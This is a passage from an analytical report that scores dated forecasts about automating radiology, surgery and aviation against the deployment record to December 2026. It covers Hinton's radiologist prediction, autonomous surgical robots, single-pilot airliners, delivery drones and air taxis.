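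Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's slightly earlier figure of $520,000 was 48% above the 2015 average. American consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so most of that increase was inflation, but pay still rose in real terms.

Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand for radiologists than the number employed. Training places limit how many people can enter the profession, so demand could weaken for some time without reducing employment. Pay or vacancies would probably fall first, and neither has fallen.

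The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, is the example journalists cite most often. Its radiology staff grew from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400 in 2025, while the clinic adopted more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The 55% rise in staff is more than five times the national rate, so Mayo is not typical, but it shows that a hospital can use a lot of AI and still want many more radiologists.

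The shortage extends to the people who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Hinton's forecast did not cover technologists, but hospitals need them to take more scans, however quickly software can read the images.

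The doctor in training who wrote the *New Republic* article knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

### How much radiologists use the software

By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and about three quarters of them (roughly 1,050) were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Almost all of the radiology devices are assistive.

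The number of products is a poor measure of how often people use them. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, which includes anyone who runs one program on one type of scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans, so the share of scans that AI helps to read is probably well below half. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

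The 48% estimate is two years old, and use has probably grown since. But when it was made, eight years after Hinton spoke and three years after his first deadline, about half of radiologists were not using the technology even as an assistant.

### Where software works without a clinician

Autonomous software is now in regular use for a few narrow diagnostic questions. The first was whether a patient has diabetic eye disease, which IDx-DR detects. The program may examine only adults not previously diagnosed with the disease, and it needs two photographs of the back of the eye, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils a photograph, the program must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

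In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. Radiologists read the rest. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of a human reader for chest X-rays used to screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. People whose X-rays look suspicious then have a laboratory test.

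These uses resemble Waymo's taxi service more than the doctor in a phone that Khosla imagined. Each has the equivalent of an operational design domain, and cases outside it go to people or further tests, so the software can be useful without matching a specialist on hard cases.

The next large use of AI could be filtering out normal scans. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) cites studies in which AI identified up to half of screening mammograms, and up to 40% of X-rays from outpatients, as almost certainly normal, so that in principle no radiologist would need to look at them. American hospitals have little reason to try this yet, because the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers also refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

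### What Hinton now says

Hinton has revised his forecast at least three times. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that Hinton was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Two months later, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He now thought he had been wrong by about a factor of three, which would move the date to around 2031, though he would not commit to that year. He partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism.

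In June 2026 Hinton called his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction" and gave two further reasons it was wrong, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). First, he had overlooked that cheaper and faster reading would lead doctors to order more scans. Second, he had misunderstood the job, basing his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

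These accounts describe different forecasts. In 2016 Hinton made a claim about capability, that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and it has partly come true. The 2025 version is a forecast about the deployment of assistive software, and it might come true by 2031. In 2026 he recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", which would require autonomous software and is much further off.

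Hinton's two newer reasons for the failure of his forecast, growing demand and radiologists' other duties, help to explain why radiologists kept their jobs but not why they still read the scans. If software had taken over the reading, it would also have read the many additional cheap scans. Of the reasons Hinton gives, only doctors' conservatism bears on why radiologists still do the reading, and there are other possible explanations, including unreliable software, payment rules and fear of lawsuits.

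Langlotz has made the most detailed forecast of what comes next. He listed radiologists' tasks, estimated how much time each of 15 uses of AI would save on each task, and combined the effects. He expects radiologists to need 33% fewer hours for the same work within five years (range 14% to 49%). The biggest savings would come from software that drafts reports and from leaving normal mammograms and X-rays to AI alone. Many of the inputs are his own estimates, because nobody has measured the effects reliably.

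Langlotz concludes that growth in imaging will probably more than offset the time saved, so radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs. But if each scan takes a third less time, hospitals need about 50% more scans to keep radiologists equally busy. He notes that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, or rose by about 41% every five years. At that rate, growth would not quite offset the time saved, and total hours would fall by roughly 5%. He also thinks 33% is towards the upper end of the likely time saving, since many hospitals will adopt the software slowly or not at all. With thousands of vacancies, American hospitals could probably absorb a 5% fall without dismissing anyone.

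## Surgery: dated forecasts and the deployment record

Dated forecasts about surgical robots are scarcer than those about driverless cars, and the ones from the 2010s were mostly more cautious. Robot builders generally expected surgeons to stay in charge, and AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought machines would need decades to match a surgeon. Surgery has changed less than driving since then, but its forecasters also predicted less change. The boldest forecasts in the table are recent.

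| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kim, surgeon, May 2016 | With the right partner, some or all of the technology in a stitching robot reaches the bedside | May 2018 | Missed, if he meant stitching without a surgeon's hands |
| Verb Surgical, September 2016 | A fully working prototype | End of 2016 | Roughly met; announced in January 2017 |
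| Verb Surgical, September 2016 | A surgical system on the market | 2020 | Missed; its successor found a first customer in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Robots surpass the best human surgeons | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, July 2025 | Their autonomous robot operates on human patients | "Within the decade" | Not yet due |
| Musk, January 2026 | Tesla's humanoid robots surpass the best surgeons and outnumber all surgeons | About January 2029 | Not yet due |

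### The forecasts of 2016

Kim led the team that built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) at Children's National, a hospital in Washington. In May 2016 the team reported that STAR had stitched the intestines of living pigs under a surgeon's supervision. Kim said the aim was "not to replace surgeons". He added that, with the right partner, some or all of the technology could reach the bedside within two years, according to Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*.

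This forecast is almost impossible to refute. "Some" of the technology could mean only the cameras that track tissue, and if nothing happened, Kim could say the team hadn't found the right partner. The team did find a partner of some kind. By mid-2017 a company called Omniboros held a licence for STAR, according to a later announcement from Children's National. If Kim meant that STAR would stitch patients by 2018, he was wrong. In 2022 it was still operating on pigs and needed specially marked tissue, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025).

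Verb Surgical had far more funding. Johnson & Johnson and Verily, Alphabet's health company, formed it in August 2015. It promised "Surgery 4.0", a combination of robotics, imaging, machine learning and data analysis that would make surgery cheaper and easier to learn. Lawrence (2016), in *Verb's Huennekens unveils vision of next-gen robotic surgery*, reported that the company expected a working prototype by the end of that year but no product on the market until 2020.

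Verb set no date for a robot that would operate alone. Its chief executive, Scott Huennekens, called Verb a "surgical platform company" rather than a robotics company in OrthoSpineNews' *Verb Surgical CEO Heunnekens says company is focusing on "digital surgery"* (2016). Verily's chief executive, Andrew Conrad, hinted at something more ambitious when he argued that robotic surgery was not using robots yet. Faulkner (2017) repeated the remark in *Verb Surgical debuts robot-assisted surgery prototype* and reported that the prototype was ready and that Huennekens considered the company on schedule.

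The project soon fell behind schedule. Johnson & Johnson bought out Verily's share in 2020 and continued with a robot called Ottava, whose four arms fold into the operating table. In October 2021 it delayed Ottava by about two years, and it later cut the number of arms from six to four (The Robot Report). The robot operated on its first trial patients in April 2025 (Johnson & Johnson, 2025). The FDA authorized it in July 2026, and the company announced its first commercial customer, an American hospital, on 19 November (Between Cases, *J&J's table-integrated surgical robot has its first commercial customer*, 2026).

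Verb's successor therefore reached the market six years late, even though a surgeon controls it throughout an operation. FDA authorization explains little of that delay. The trial began more than four years after Verb's forecast date, and authorization came only 15 months after the first patient entered the trial. Some of the earlier design work may have been aimed at satisfying the FDA, but the dates suggest that Johnson & Johnson spent most of the time building the machine.

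Journalists sometimes went further than the engineers. EEDesignIt's *STAR* invited readers to think of the robot's work as "driverless surgery" but gave no date for performing it on people. Optics & Photonics News was more careful in 2016, explaining that soft tissue changes shape during an operation and that tying knots is hard to program.

### What surgeons use in 2026

The dominant surgical robot is still da Vinci, which Intuitive Surgical launched in 1999. The surgeon sits at a console and controls the camera and instruments. Intuitive claims that its latest model has more than 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier one, the Xi (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). In September 2026 the company announced European clearance for instruments that let the surgeon feel how hard they are pushing or pulling. Neither improvement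 automates any part of the operation.

Da Vinci's new competitors work in much the same way. American regulators approved Medtronic's Hugo in 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*, 2026) and Ottava in 2026. Johnson & Johnson (2026) advertises Ottava as "built for automation", but the surgeon still does the cutting and stitching. The automation is limited to moving the arms into preset positions before and after surgery and keeping them aligned when the table tilts.

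Lee and colleagues provide the best count of surgical robots by level of autonomy. Of the 49 robots in their review, they put 42 (86%) at level 1, under the surgeon's continuous control. Four were at level 2, including one that moves its own camera, and three were at level 3, where the robot proposes the plan.

The three level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011, 2011 and 2015, and no robot first cleared in the next eight years reached that level. Most of the change was at level 2, where three of the four robots date from 2017 or later. Makers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as steering the camera and measuring distances.

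The count covers robot models rather than operations, so it cannot show how many patients each kind treats. It also stops in December 2023, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. Two reviews from the second half of 2026, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* and *The robotic PIANO*, still use its figures.

### Machines that cut to a plan

A few machines do cut, drill or irradiate patients by themselves, and the first of them came long before the forecasts of 2016. *Implementing Robotic Gynecologic Surgery* dates ROBODOC, a robot for hip replacements, to 1992. With such a robot, the surgeon first plans the shape and position of the implant cavity on a CT scan. In the operating theatre, the team holds the bone still and touches a probe to points on it so that the robot can match the bone to the scan. The robot then mills the cavity while the surgeon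 watches, ready to stop it. ROBODOC later became the subject of lawsuits in Germany, but its successor, TSolution One, uses the same method and is one of the three robots at level 3 in Lee and colleagues' count.

The other two robots at that level are ARTAS and Mona Lisa. ARTAS harvests hair for transplants. It finds each follicle with cameras, works out the best angle for removing it and adjusts when the patient moves. Mona Lisa assists with biopsies for suspected prostate cancer. It proposes where to take samples and then positions the needle guide.

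*Surgery 4.0*, which rates such machines more generously, adds two examples that people seldom think of as robots. In its account of laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and attaches the laser to the eye, and the machine then cuts a flap in the cornea and reshapes the tissue beneath. In radiosurgery, doctors plan a dose of radiation for a target in the brain, and the machine aims and delivers it. Some dental robots can also drill the hole for an implant or insert the implant without the dentist holding the tool, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*.

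In nearly all these procedures, the target stays in its planned position. Bone is rigid, the skull keeps the brain almost still, and a suction ring holds the eye. Hair follicles move with the patient, but they are on the surface, where a camera can follow them. Axel Krieger, an engineer on the STAR project, explained in 2016 that autonomous surgery had been limited to rigid anatomy because it was more predictable. Orthopaedics has also attracted manufacturers of surgeon-controlled robots, and a third of the new models since 2015 were for spines, knees or hips.

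The surgeon can also see and correct the plan before the machine starts. Even ARTAS and TSolution One, which produce their own plans, need a surgeon's approval. The hardest judgements, such as whether to operate and how much to remove, are therefore made before the machine touches the patient.

Stopping a bone mill or a radiation beam halfway is also fairly safe, because the patient is usually stable and the surgeon has time to think. A robot that nicks an artery while removing a gallbladder can't safely stop and wait, because the patient will keep bleeding until someone acts. A level 4 car can stop on the shoulder, but much of surgery has no similarly safe way to stop.

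*Surgery 4.0* treats these machines as proof that medicine accepted autonomy long ago without calling it that, and even places pacemakers at level 5 "in all but name". *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a review from July 2026, takes the usual view that no surgical robot has reached level 5. A pacemaker works for years without a doctor's involvement, but it sends electrical pulses to the heart and doesn't operate on anyone. The other examples are better evidence, because they show that surgeons and regulators will let a machine cut by itself when its task is narrow enough. Robots had already cut patients without a surgeon's hand on the tool by 2016, so any prediction that year that they soon would was out of date.

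### Soft tissue in living patients

Robots have also removed soft tissue from living patients without a surgeon guiding each movement. The clearest case is AquaBeam, which the FDA authorized in 2017 for prostate surgery. The surgeon maps the tissue to be removed, using ultrasound and a camera inside the urinary tract, and the robot then cuts it away with a jet of water. Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 2 because it carries out a task that a human has planned. Laser eye surgery and hair harvesting also involve soft tissue, so the common claim that robots can work alone only on bone is too strong.

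The robot used by Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, may be another case. It inserts into the brain threads too fine for a human hand to place, but how autonomous it is depends on how closely a surgeon directs each insertion. Its first patient also showed why soft tissue is difficult. Some threads pulled out of the brain after the operation, and only about 15% were still in place, according to press reports cited in Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts robots will outshine even the best surgeons*.

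No robot appears to have stitched or dissected soft tissue in a living patient while adjusting on its own to the tissue's movement. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology*, which found that the more advanced demonstrations had used only animals or tissue outside the body. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October, likewise describes the evidence for AI performing parts of an operation as mostly preclinical, meaning it predates any trials on people.

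*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a recent source, seems to contradict this by describing the 6% of FDA-cleared robots at level 3 as capable of suturing or handling tissue autonomously. But that 6% consists of Lee and colleagues' three robots, which mill bone, harvest hair and guide biopsy needles, and none of them sutures.

### Forecasts made since 2025

Krieger moved to Johns Hopkins University, where his team built a robot called SRT-H that learned from videos of surgeons. In 2025 it performed one long phase of gallbladder removal on organs outside a living body. New Atlas' *Autonomous robot surgeon removes organs with 100% success rate* reported that the team expected to use it on human patients "within the decade". That could mean by 2030 or by 2035, and a single trial patient would fulfil the forecast. It is still bolder than Kim's, because it concerns the whole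 robot rather than some of its technology.

Musk's forecasts are much bolder. In 2025 he wrote that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five. In an interview published on 6 January 2026, he cut the time to "three years at scale", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026). He was now talking about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and said there would probably be more Optimus robots that were great surgeons than there were surgeons on Earth. Fortune (2026) reported the date as 2030, but three years from the interview is January 2029.

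The world has more than a million surgeons, so Musk was forecasting a million machines within a few years, as he had with robotaxis in 2019. Optimus already has a history of delays. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*, Musk suggested in 2022 that the first production models might be available the next year, and in 2024 he gave 2026 as the target for selling them.

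The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told the newspaper that Musk's claim was "not credible". He argued that human bodies vary too much for accurate programming and that it would take years to compare the results of robots and surgeons. He also said that robots still could not drive taxis safely through city streets and that surgery was just as hard. Waymo was already running a driverless taxi service in several cities, so that comparison was out of date. His argument about programming is also weaker now, because robots like SRT-H learn from examples rather than following instructions written for every kind of body.

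Caplan's point about comparing results is much harder to answer. Ottava needed 15 months to get from its first trial patient to authorization for ten kinds of abdominal operation, and a surgeon does all the operating. In the three years to January 2029, Optimus would have to pass similar trials in every major branch of surgery, Tesla would have to build the robots, and hospitals would have to buy them.

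Humanoid robots have begun to operate, though not by themselves. In July 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that two humanoids, each about five feet tall, had helped remove gallbladders from living pigs. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times during the operations, and the procedures took much longer than they would have with existing surgical robots. The researchers hope to develop an autonomous surgical assistant. But they think even the remote-controlled version is years away from use on patients, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

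## Aviation: dated forecasts and the deployment record

In 2010 autopilots already flew most of a typical airline journey, so aviation began the decade with more automation than driving, diagnosis or surgery. Forecasters expected airliners to need fewer pilots and small aircraft to deliver parcels and serve as taxis. By December 2026 no large airliner was flying with fewer pilots than before. Delivery drones had arrived late but were spreading quickly, and air taxi services had hardly begun.

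| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer, aircraft manufacturer, June 2010 | Airliners that one pilot can fly | 2020 to 2025 | Missed |
| Thales, cockpit supplier, July 2010 | Technology for single-pilot airliners | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon, December 2013 | Amazon delivers small parcels by drone | 2017 or 2018 | About four years late in the US |
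| Uber, 2017 | Air taxi demonstrations in Dallas and Dubai | 2020 | Missed |
| UBS, Swiss bank, August 2017 | Full-size cargo planes fly without pilots | Early 2020s | Missed |
| UBS, same report | Remotely controlled passenger planes are technically possible | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Uber, June 2019 | Paid air taxi service | 2023 | Missed; Uber sold the project in 2020 |
| Airbus and Cathay Pacific, plan reported in June 2021 | A350 flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise | 2025 | Missed |
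| Amazon, August 2026 | Drone delivery in nearly 500 US cities and towns | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| Uber and Zipline, August 2026 | A million drone deliveries a day | 2029 | Not yet due |

### Airliners with one pilot or none

The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer was the first airliner maker to admit publicly that it was studying single-pilot airliners. Luiz Sergio Chiessi, its vice-president for airline market intelligence, hoped to offer "single-pilot capability, at least" between 2020 and 2025 (Doyle, 2010, *Embraer reveals vision for single-pilot airliners*). He thought new air traffic control systems in Europe and the United States would make this possible, but he also called it "very difficult to predict" and described the idea as a vision that nobody had analysed in detail.

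Chiessi's forecast was about capability. He promised an aircraft that one pilot could fly, whether or not regulators let airlines use it that way. The forecast still failed, because Embraer's newest airliners, the E2 jets, which entered service in 2018, need two pilots. Others kept citing it without its caveats. In 2017, UBS listed Embraer's preparations as a sign of progress, and Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute repeated Chiessi's statement in *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019).

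Thales was more careful, aiming its own single-pilot research at about 2030. Its innovation director told AIN (2010) that the replacements for the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 would "certainly" have two crew. The updated versions of both aircraft, which airlines began flying in 2016 and 2017, do have two. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said in 2011 that a pilotless airliner was "just a question of when", according to Uniting Aviation's *The future of flight*. He gave no date, so no event could prove him wrong.

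UBS published the most widely reported forecast in August 2017. Its analysts wrote that, "technically speaking", remotely controlled planes carrying passengers and cargo could appear by 2025, according to Business Jet Traveler's *UBS*. They estimated that airlines and other operators could save $35 billion a year on pilots, training, fuel and insurance, and that fares could fall by about 10%, according to Quartz. They expected pilotless cargo planes to come first, perhaps by the early 2020s, according to Air Cargo News' *Pilotless freighters ‘by early 2020s’, says report* (2017).

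The report was more cautious than the headlines. AVweb's *Pilotless Transport Aircraft By 2025 Says UBS* explained below its headline that the date referred only to technical feasibility, not regulatory approval or passenger acceptance. A claim that such aircraft "could appear" in that sense is almost impossible to refute. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a single-engine cargo plane for 12 minutes with nobody aboard, while a pilot supervised from the ground. Under a generous reading, that flight might count. The forecast about full-size freighters is easier to judge, because no airline flies one without pilots.

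UBS also asked about 8,000 people whether they would fly on a pilotless plane. 17% said they probably would and 54% said they probably would not. AVweb reported that 46% were willing, a figure that seems to count undecided respondents as willing.

#### The plan for the A350

Airbus set a narrower goal than UBS or Embraer. Through Project Connect, it aimed to certify the A350, a long-haul jet, for eMCO, in which one pilot rests during part of the cruise. Long flights would then need two pilots instead of three or four. Industry sources told Reuters in June 2021 that these flights would start in 2025 with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific, according to Rappler's version of the story.

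Cathay confirmed it was working with Airbus but said it had "not committed in any way to being the launch customer". EASA, the European regulator, saw "significant risk" to the 2025 date. Lufthansa had also worked on the project but had no plans to use the result. A source close to the airline said the aircraft would have to handle every possible situation for 15 minutes without a pilot's input, and that nobody could guarantee this. Given these doubts, the 2025 date is better read as a target than as a forecast shared by everyone involved.

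EASA's own schedule soon ruled the date out. Its research on the risks began in late 2022 and was due to run until the third quarter of 2025, according to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. The agency intended to use the results when writing the rules. The research found that nobody could yet show eMCO to be as safe as normal flights. Vasile reports in *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* that EASA now places its hopes in a "smart cockpit" that would take over more of the pilots' work and monitor their alertness.

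The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the outcome and called the push for eMCO "commercially driven", according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. The association is not neutral, since its members' jobs are at stake, but airlines are open about the commercial motive. Michael O'Leary, the head of Ryanair, has said he would like a single pilot on his 737s. European and American rules still require two pilots on every large airliner.

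### What already flies itself

The first working autopilot flew in 1914. A modern one follows a programmed route and holds the aircraft's height and speed. Crews usually switch it on soon after take-off and leave it on until shortly before landing.

Automatic landing is also old. A British Trident airliner made the first one with paying passengers in June 1965. The autopilot follows radio beams from the runway, correcting when the aircraft is too far left, right, high or low. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the remaining height, and the autopilot raises the nose for touchdown. Airlines use automatic landing mostly in fog. It works only at runways with suitable equipment, and the pilots have to set it up, watch it and abandon the landing if something looks wrong.

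Take-off remained manual for much longer than landing. In December 2019 an Airbus A350 took off by itself eight times at Toulouse, using cameras and image recognition instead of radio beams to find the centre of the runway. By the time Airbus finished the project in mid-2020, test aircraft could also taxi and land this way. Airbus had made more than 500 flights, but about 450 of them only collected video, and six tested the complete system. Those six flights could show that the idea worked, but they were far too few to show that it met the regulators' standard of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

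Garmin, an American electronics company, went further with small aircraft. Its Autoland system, first certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2020, can take over if the pilot collapses. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on distance, weather, runway length and fuel, announces the planned landing by radio, then lands, brakes and stops the engine. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically, and the two pilots, who were conscious, chose to let it land the plane near Denver.

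Autoland shows that software can complete a flight without a pilot, but it has to meet a much lower standard than software that replaces a healthy pilot. When the only pilot is unconscious, the alternative is usually a crash, so a system that worked nine times out of ten would save many lives. If an airline used the same system on every flight, one flight in ten would crash. Controllers also clear other traffic for an emergency, which they could not do for every arrival.

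Automated systems handle normal flights well, but designers have relied on people to handle abnormal ones. If an autopilot loses reliable data, it switches off and leaves the pilots to fly. This happened to Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic while the captain was resting. The two co-pilots lost control, and all 228 people aboard died. The source close to Lufthansa cited the crash as evidence that the cruise phase can suddenly become dangerous. But two pilots were at the controls, so a supporter of automation could equally cite it as a case of human error.

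An autopilot that relies on pilots for help in this way is at most level 3 on the driving scale. An airliner in the middle of an ocean cannot pull over as a car can, and it may be hours from a runway. Removing the last pilot requires software that can continue the flight after a failure, which automatic take-off does not provide.

### How airliners lost the flight engineer

Airlines have reduced their cockpit crews before. Large airliners of the 1940s could have a cockpit crew of five: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Airlines phased out the navigator and radio operator first, then the engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel, electrical systems and cabin pressure from a separate panel.

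From 1948, American rules required a flight engineer on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight limit and began to set crew size by workload. The Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 entered service in the next few years with two-person cockpits. Pilots' unions objected, and some airlines, including United, kept a third person in the 737 cockpit for more than a decade.

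When the Air Line Pilots Association threatened to strike in 1981 over crew size on the next generation of aircraft, President Reagan appointed a task force, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July the task force reported that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. Boeing had already begun building 767s with three-person cockpits and converted them for two. In 1989 the 747-400 brought the two-pilot cockpit to the largest airliner of the time.

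The change therefore took 24 years to get from the new workload rule to the biggest aircraft, even though the technology was largely ready and regulators were willing. Older jets kept their engineers until airlines retired them, in some cases after 2000. Forecasters could have used this history as a rough guide, and 2020 or 2025 would then have looked very early for the end of the second pilot.

Removing the second pilot is harder than removing the flight engineer was, for two reasons. First, by 1981 airlines had flown two-pilot DC-9s and 737s for over a decade, which gave the task force a record to examine, but no airline has flown large jets with one pilot. Small business jets offer some evidence, since regulators allow a single pilot to fly Embraer's Phenom, though Doyle reported that customers sometimes demanded two anyway. Second, removing the engineer still left two people who could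 check each other's work and take over from each other in an emergency, while a single pilot has no one to do either.

EASA now wants manufacturers to try smart cockpits first on normal two-pilot flights, which would build a record like the one the task force had. An upgrade to existing A350s could spread fairly quickly after that. If airlines need new aircraft, the change will again depend on how fast they replace their fleets.

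### Delivery drones

Bezos showed a prototype delivery drone on *60 Minutes* on 1 December 2013. He described an electric aircraft that would fly without anyone steering it, carry up to five pounds up to ten miles and reach the customer in half an hour. He ruled out a launch before 2015 because he did not expect FAA rules any earlier. He added, "But could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so," according to the transcript in CBS News' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013).

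Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, recalls Bezos's forecast as an estimate that the service was at least four or five years away. Read that way, the forecast gave only an earliest date, and it was correct. But Bezos had just called himself an optimist, so he was more likely giving a hopeful date. Amazon delivered a parcel in an English trial in December 2016 and began regular deliveries in two small American towns in late 2022, about four years after the end of his range.

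Other companies began drone deliveries sooner. Zipline, an American company, started flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, and Google's sister company Wing opened a delivery service in a Virginia town in 2019. A forecast that some company somewhere would deliver goods by drone within five years would have come true.

Bezos described the drone itself quite accurately. Amazon's drones carry up to five pounds, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026). Each site serves about 175 square miles, which implies a range of about 7.5 miles. The fastest orders arrive in 30 minutes, but most take about an hour.

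#### How many deliveries

In August 2026 Amazon was making thousands of drone deliveries a day from 11 American sites and had made hundreds of thousands since January. Drone delivery was still a tiny part of its business. On the day after Bezos's broadcast in 2013, Amazon expected to take orders for more than 300 items a second. At that rate, a day of drone deliveries in 2026 equalled less than a minute of orders. The company planned to serve six times as many towns by drone before the end of the year.

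Zipline has grown faster. It had completed a total of 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). Between January and early November, it made more than a million in the Dallas–Fort Worth area alone, or over 3,200 a day (Dina, 2026, *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*). In October, half its orders arrived within 19 minutes, faster than Bezos had promised.

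Walsh (2026), in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*, reports that Zipline has asked the FAA to approve up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson. That is 40 times its average in Dallas–Fort Worth. The figure is a maximum for an environmental review and, like Waymo's orders for "up to" 82,000 cars, may be a poor guide to actual use. Uber wants a million deliveries a day with Zipline by 2029. Zipline could probably make enough drones, since its factory can build 20,000 a year, but it would also need sites, customers and permission to fly.

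#### The missing rule

The FAA issued its first general rule for small commercial drones in 2016, a year after Bezos's earliest date. The rule normally requires the operator to keep the drone in sight, which makes delivering parcels across a city impractical. Companies can fly further only with waivers or exemptions. According to Mogg (2026), in *Delivery Drone Services Are Taking Off, But Major Challenges Still Exist*, applying for them is complicated and slows expansion into new places.

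The proposed Part 108 rule would let qualified operators fly drones beyond their own sight without a separate waiver for each operation. Congress told the FAA to propose the rule by September 2024, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 7 August 2025. The FAA also missed President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final version. Four days before the legal deadline of 7 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House had been reviewing the final text since 10 July.

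DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over who must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, except near airports and over the most crowded areas. The pilot of an old light aircraft might have to avoid a small drone that is hard to see. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions.

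The dispute concerns a technical problem as well as paperwork, because drones still have accidents. Mogg describes an Amazon drone that struck a building in February 2026 and a Wing drone that landed on an Australian power line in 2022, cutting power to several thousand residents. Residents also complain about noise, and strong wind or heavy rain can stop flights. Industry officials told Aviation Week's *Waypoint* that the rule would be only a starting point for large-scale service.

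### Air taxis

In October 2016, Uber published its plan for flying taxis, small electric aircraft that would take off and land vertically and let passengers skip city traffic. Uber expected pilots to fly them at first and automation to replace the pilots later. In 2017, Business Jet Traveler reported, it was negotiating with Dubai and Dallas–Fort Worth over demonstrations in 2020. By 2019, it was promising a commercial service in 2023.

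Neither the demonstrations nor the service took place. In December 2020 Uber sold the project to Joby Aviation, a Californian company developing one of the aircraft. Although Uber planned to use pilots, its forecast failed because it depended on manufacturers finishing and certifying a new kind of aircraft within a few years.

Joby and its rival Archer have since delayed their first passenger operations to 2027 while they wait for FAA certification (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, 2026). Both companies' aircraft seat a pilot and four passengers. Some passengers have already flown in air taxis in New York and California, Planetizen reported on 23 November (*Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis*, 2026). Those flights count as demonstrations rather than deployment because the two companies involved used market survey certificates, which the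 FAA issues for showing an aircraft to possible customers before full certification.

Dubai's planned air taxi service is the closest to the airport shuttle that Uber imagined. As of July 2026, it was due to open that year, but the city now aims for the first half of 2027, with two aircraft flying between Dubai Marina and the international airport, according to *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026). The landing sites are ready. The service still needs Joby's aircraft and the remaining approvals, according to *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* (Browning, 2026).

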